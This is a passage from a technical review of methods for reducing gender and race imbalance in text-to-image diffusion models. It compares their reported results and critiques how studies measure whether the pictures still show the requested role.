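Because a classifier measures the shares, its mistakes affect the balance that training produces. Suppose it labels 20% of the women as men and 2% of the men as women. Training stops when the measured share of women reaches 50%, which the training log would show as a perfect result. But the true share q then satisfies 0.8q + 0.02(1 − q) = 0.5, so about 62% of the people are women.

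### Editing the layers that read the prompt

Cross-attention layers let the prompt influence the picture by multiplying each word's vector by matrices of learned weights. *TIME*, a method from *Editing Implicit Assumptions in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2023), edits those matrices to change the default for an unstated attribute. If the layers respond to "nurse" more as they did to "male nurse", more of the generated nurses should be men. A formula gives the new weights directly, so the edit needs no training pictures.

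Changing a matrix for one word also affects similar words. Let c be the vector for "nurse", with length 1, and suppose the output for "nurse" should change by d. The smallest change to the matrix that achieves this adds the product of d and c (as a column and a row), which changes the output for any other word c′ by

$$(c \cdot c')\,d$$

If "caregiver" has a similarity of 0.7 to "nurse", it gets 70% of the change. That may be welcome for "caregiver", but not for "nun".

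*Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (2023) deals with this interference by adding a list of concepts to preserve. Its method, UCE, looks for a new matrix W′ that minimises

$$\sum_{i \in E} \lVert W'c_i - v_i\rVert^2 + \sum_{j \in K} \lVert W'c_j - Wc_j\rVert^2$$

E contains the concepts to edit, v_i is the desired output for each, and K contains the concepts whose outputs should stay as they were under the old matrix W. This problem also has an exact solution. To balance the groups shown for a job, the program mixes the directions for different groups into v_i, generates test pictures, labels them and adjusts the mixture. K serves the same purpose as the exempted words did for word embeddings, and someone still has to decide what goes on the list.

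Korada, Lolla and Biswas (2025), in *Fully Unsupervised Self-debiasing of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, reproduce results for both methods on an early Stable Diffusion model. The scores run from 0 for an even split between the sexes to 1 for a single sex, so 0.78 means an 89/11 split and 0.20 means 60/40.

| Job | Unedited | TIME | UCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Librarian | 0.86 | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| Teacher | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.06 |
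| Analyst | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.20 |
| Doctor | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.20 |

### Editing both halves of the model

Fine-tuning a text encoder leaves the denoising network unchanged, while TIME and UCE edit the denoising network and leave the text encoder unchanged. Mansi, Kori and Leofante (2026) argue in *Efficient bias mitigation in T2I diffusion models using Concept Graphs* that the two components learned to work together, so changing only one can produce pictures that no longer show the role named in the prompt.

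CO-ALIGN first compares "nurse" with "male nurse" and "female nurse" in the text encoder, where "nurse" is closer to "female nurse". Training moves "nurse" until it is equally close to both, while a penalty keeps the other two in place. It then does the same in the denoising network, where it compares concepts by which cross-attention weights matter most for drawing them. Another penalty discourages changes to unrelated pictures.

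The researchers used Stable Diffusion 1.5 to make 500 pictures for each of four jobs (nurse, doctor, firefighter and receptionist). The distance in the table is zero when the pictures are split evenly between men and women. FID measures picture quality, with lower scores being better, and the CLIP score measures how well the pictures match the prompt.

| Method | Distance from an even split | FID | CLIP score |
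|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.564 | 120.1 | 0.616 |
| Fine-tuning (Shen and colleagues) | 0.050 | 161.5 | 0.610 |
| UCE | 0.412 | 132.6 | 0.616 |
| CO-ALIGN | 0.032 | 98.9 | 0.615 |

For one job, a distance of 0.564 would mean a split of about 90/10, and a distance of 0.032 would mean about 52/48. UCE did much worse here than in its own tests, which used different jobs and prompts, so its ranking depends on the set-up. Fine-tuning balanced gender almost as well as CO-ALIGN but hardly changed the mix of ages.

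Mansi and colleagues also used LLaVA, a vision-language model, to check whether each picture showed the right job. CO-ALIGN produced 88% fewer off-target pictures than the unedited model. This check comes closer to testing concept retention than FID does, but the prompts were worded as "face of a nurse". A close-up of a face leaves out the patient, the ward and most of the uniform, so LLaVA had little evidence of the job except a collar, perhaps a cap, and the person. The method also needs further work before anyone can use it on the transformer-based models that have largely replaced Stable Diffusion 1.5.

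### Steering while the picture forms

Steering changes a network's activations without changing its weights. *Embedding Arithmetic* stores an averaged direction for each group. For each picture, it picks a group at random according to the target distribution, then adds that group's direction, multiplied by a strength α, to the prompt's vector, much like the embedding steering Dai and colleagues tested.

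Sambandham and Schön tested jobs that they hadn't used to build the directions, with 100 pictures for each combination of job, model and method. They measured the gender mix by its entropy, which is 1 for an even split, and used a Concept Coherence Score to measure how well the pictures still showed the job. The results below are for steering gender only.

| Model and job | Gender entropy, before and after | Coherence, before and after |
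|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev, nurse | 0.00 → 0.95 | 0.57 → 0.57 |
| FLUX.1-dev, mechanic | 0.08 → 1.00 | 0.64 → 0.61 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, nurse | 0.00 → 0.81 | 0.62 → 0.60 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, mechanic | 0.00 → 0.99 | 0.69 → 0.66 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, flight attendant | 0.00 → 0.39 | 0.67 → 0.68 |

An entropy of 0.95 corresponds to a 63/37 split, and 0.39 to a 92/8 split. Steering race as well made FLUX's nurses much more racially varied (from 0.21 to 0.80), but their gender entropy was only 0.68, or about 82/18.

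The strength α needed to change the depicted person's gender depends on the job. In a separate test, carpenters changed from men to women at about 0.75, while nurses changed from women to men only at about 1.5. Image coherence fell sharply above 3, so a stronger default leaves a narrower range of strengths that change the person without spoiling the picture. The main test used 1.25 for every job.

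Adding one vector to the whole prompt can make the people within a picture less varied. Sambandham and Schön report in *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) that, in pictures of two to four people made with FLUX, *Embedding Arithmetic* nearly halved the variety of race and gender within each picture, from 0.524 to 0.285 on a scale from 0 to 1. Everyone in a group of nurses, for example, moved towards the same demographic.

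The new method finds the outline of each person early in denoising, runs the network again with a different direction for each one, and applies each change only inside that person's outline. Variety within pictures rose to 0.794. But the method overcorrects by steering regardless of what the prompt specifies, so a request for "four male doctors" also produces a mix of men and women.

The same study tested FairImagen. On FLUX, FairImagen barely changed the mix of races or the variety within pictures. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, it reduced the racial imbalance from 0.615 to 0.385, where 0 is an even mix. This suggests that success on one model may not carry over to another, although the test wasn't a repeat of the original, because Sambandham and Schön had to adapt the method to both models and used prompts about groups.

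### Balancing groups that nobody has named

Korada and colleagues' method, SelfDebias, doesn't need a list of attributes. It generates 2,000 pictures from one prompt, records activity in the middle of the denoising network, and trains a small network to predict each picture's CLIP vector from that activity. It then sorts the predicted vectors into clusters. When it makes a new batch, it estimates what share of the batch will fall into each cluster and adjusts the activity at each step to make the shares more even.

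When SelfDebias used two clusters for faces, they happened to match men and women. The distance from an even split fell from 0.317 to 0.009, and FID improved slightly, from 72.4 to 70.5. With more clusters, the mixes of race and age improved too, but FID worsened to 87.1. For jobs, SelfDebias scored 0.18 for doctors and 0.06 for librarians on the scale used for TIME and UCE, about the same as UCE.

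The difficulty with SelfDebias is that its clusters can reflect any difference between pictures, not only demographic ones. For the prompt "a peaceful moment", it reduced the number of pictures without people from 20 of 32 to 16. For "a fantasy creature", it increased the share of humanlike creatures from 30% to 40%. Korada and colleagues present these results as successes, but it is hard to say why half the pictures of a peaceful moment should contain people.

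When applied to images of nurses, the method could find one cluster in scrubs and another in everyday clothes, and balance those, because it doesn't distinguish a demographic correlate from a feature that defines the role. In their tests of jobs, the researchers reduced this risk by taking the clusters from the prompt "a photo of a person", where differences in uniform matter less.

*Debias Anything* goes back to naming the attribute, with short sentences such as "a person with eyeglasses" and "a person without eyeglasses". At each step, the program estimates which sentence each unfinished picture is closest to. It then assigns a fixed number of pictures to each value and pushes each picture towards its value. If the target is half women in a batch of ten, it pushes the five pictures already closest to showing women towards showing women, and the other five towards showing men. This changes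 fewer pictures than assigning them at random would.

On Stable Diffusion 1.5, with the same four jobs that Mansi and colleagues used, the gender distance fell from 0.564 to 0.200, which for a single job corresponds to a gender split of about 64/36. D'Audiffret and colleagues note that guidance can only push towards pictures the model can make, and that male nurses "remain hard to reach". On a model that generates only faces, guidance made the faces sharper, but in the examples they all looked straight at the camera. A second term in the method, which favours unusual pictures, restored some of the variety.

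### What the retention scores measure

Nearly all these studies report that debiasing did little harm to the pictures, or even improved them. Whether these results show good concept retention depends on the score each study used.

FID (Fréchet Inception Distance) compares two sets of pictures. A neural network turns every picture into a vector, and the score is

$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_1 - \mu_2 \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right)$$

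where μ and Σ are the average and the covariance of the vectors in each set. It is zero when these match. FID detects blurred or distorted pictures, but it never asks whether any particular picture shows a nurse.

FID can also change because different people appear in the images. D'Audiffret and colleagues measured it against a balanced reference set. A model that drew 100 flawless female nurses would score worse for being unlike that set, and could improve its score by drawing men, even if the uniforms got worse. An improved FID is therefore partly a second measurement of the demographic mix.

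CLIP scores compare a picture's vector with the prompt's vector, so they provide some information about whether the picture matches the role. But the differences between methods are often tiny. In Mansi and colleagues' test, every method scored between 0.600 and 0.622, although they reported large differences in how many pictures were off target. Some studies also compare each new picture with the original, which gives higher scores to methods that change less. If the original nurse was a woman, the change that debiasing is meant to make can lower the score.

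The Concept Coherence Score is a more direct measure. It is the average probability that three models that answer questions about pictures give to "yes" when prompted with "Answer only with yes or no: Is the person in this image a nurse?" The score can detect when an edit makes the nurses less recognizable as nurses. It fell from 0.62 to 0.48 when Sambandham and Schön tried an older method called Concept Algebra on Stable Diffusion 3.5's nurses.

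However, they validated the score only for carpenters, using 30 real photographs, 30 generated pictures and 30 unrelated pictures. The typical score was above 0.45 for both sets of carpenters and below 0.25 for the unrelated pictures. So the score can distinguish a carpenter from a random picture, but the test didn't include a carpenter without tools or a plumber. The score might therefore stay high for pictures of nurses even if they no longer showed the nurses looking after patients.

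A scorer may also favour the usual sex for a job, as Abdel Magid and colleagues found with CLIP and similar models. If the average score is s_w for women and s_m for men who are doing exactly the same work, a batch with a share q of women scores

$$q\,s_w + (1-q)\,s_m$$

Suppose images of women nurses score 0.60 on average (s_w) and images of men nurses score 0.50 (s_m). If a batch changes from all women to half women, its average score falls from 0.60 to 0.55, even if the uniforms and bedsides are as clear as before. The losses of two or three hundredths in *Embedding Arithmetic* are small enough to come from such a change in gender mix, but they could also reflect a real decline in how clearly the images show what was asked for.

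Other automatic scores can rise even when pictures match the prompt less well. In the study of groups, *Embedding Arithmetic* on FLUX raised a score for visual appeal by 0.336 but lowered the CLIP score from 0.321 to 0.236. Sambandham and Schön also showed pairs of pictures to 65 people, who said that the newer method matched the prompt better than *Embedding Arithmetic* in 89% of comparisons. These judgments were consistent with the CLIP score but not with the score for visual appeal. Against the unedited model, the newer method won 46% of the comparisons for matching the prompt, close to a tie. That is the best direct evidence in these studies that steering can change who appears without making the picture match the prompt less well.

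### A direct check

Even those raters judged whole pictures, so we can't tell from their answers which features survived. A better test would record the people and the role separately. One group of labellers would note each person's apparent sex, age and skin colour. Another would note each person's clothing and surroundings, any visible equipment, and whether they are caring for a patient.

Results for the role should be kept separate for men and women. Suppose all the nurses in the original pictures are women, and 90% of them are caring for a patient. After debiasing, half the nurses are men, and 90% of the women and 60% of the men are caring for a patient. The women are unchanged and the men are much less clearly nurses, but the overall figure of 75% makes it look as if every picture got somewhat worse.

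To find out whether debiasing caused the problem, researchers could prompt the unedited model for "a male nurse". If only 60% of those men are caring for patients too, the model already had the problem, and debiasing only made it draw more male nurses. If the figure is 90%, debiasing caused the problem. About 200 pictures in each group would be enough to detect a fall from 90% to 80% four times out of five.

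People should also rate how good an example of a nurse each picture is, since a list of features can miss something that matters. The instructions would have to distinguish a typical nurse from an excellent one, as Rosch and Mervis did using dogs as an example. Typicality depends partly on frequency, so raters may rate male nurses lower because they are less common, however well the picture shows their work. Comparing the edited model's pictures of men with those the unedited model made when asked for male nurses would largely remove that effect. Raters could also judge a second copy of each picture with the face and hair covered.

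Finally, the test needs prompts whose attributes must stay the same, such as "a nun", "a male nurse", "four male doctors" and "the Apollo 11 astronauts". These should be scored separately from prompts such as "a nurse", because averaging the two kinds could make a bad method look acceptable. A method that changes nothing would do as well as the unedited model on "a nun", and one that mixes every group would do well on "a nurse".
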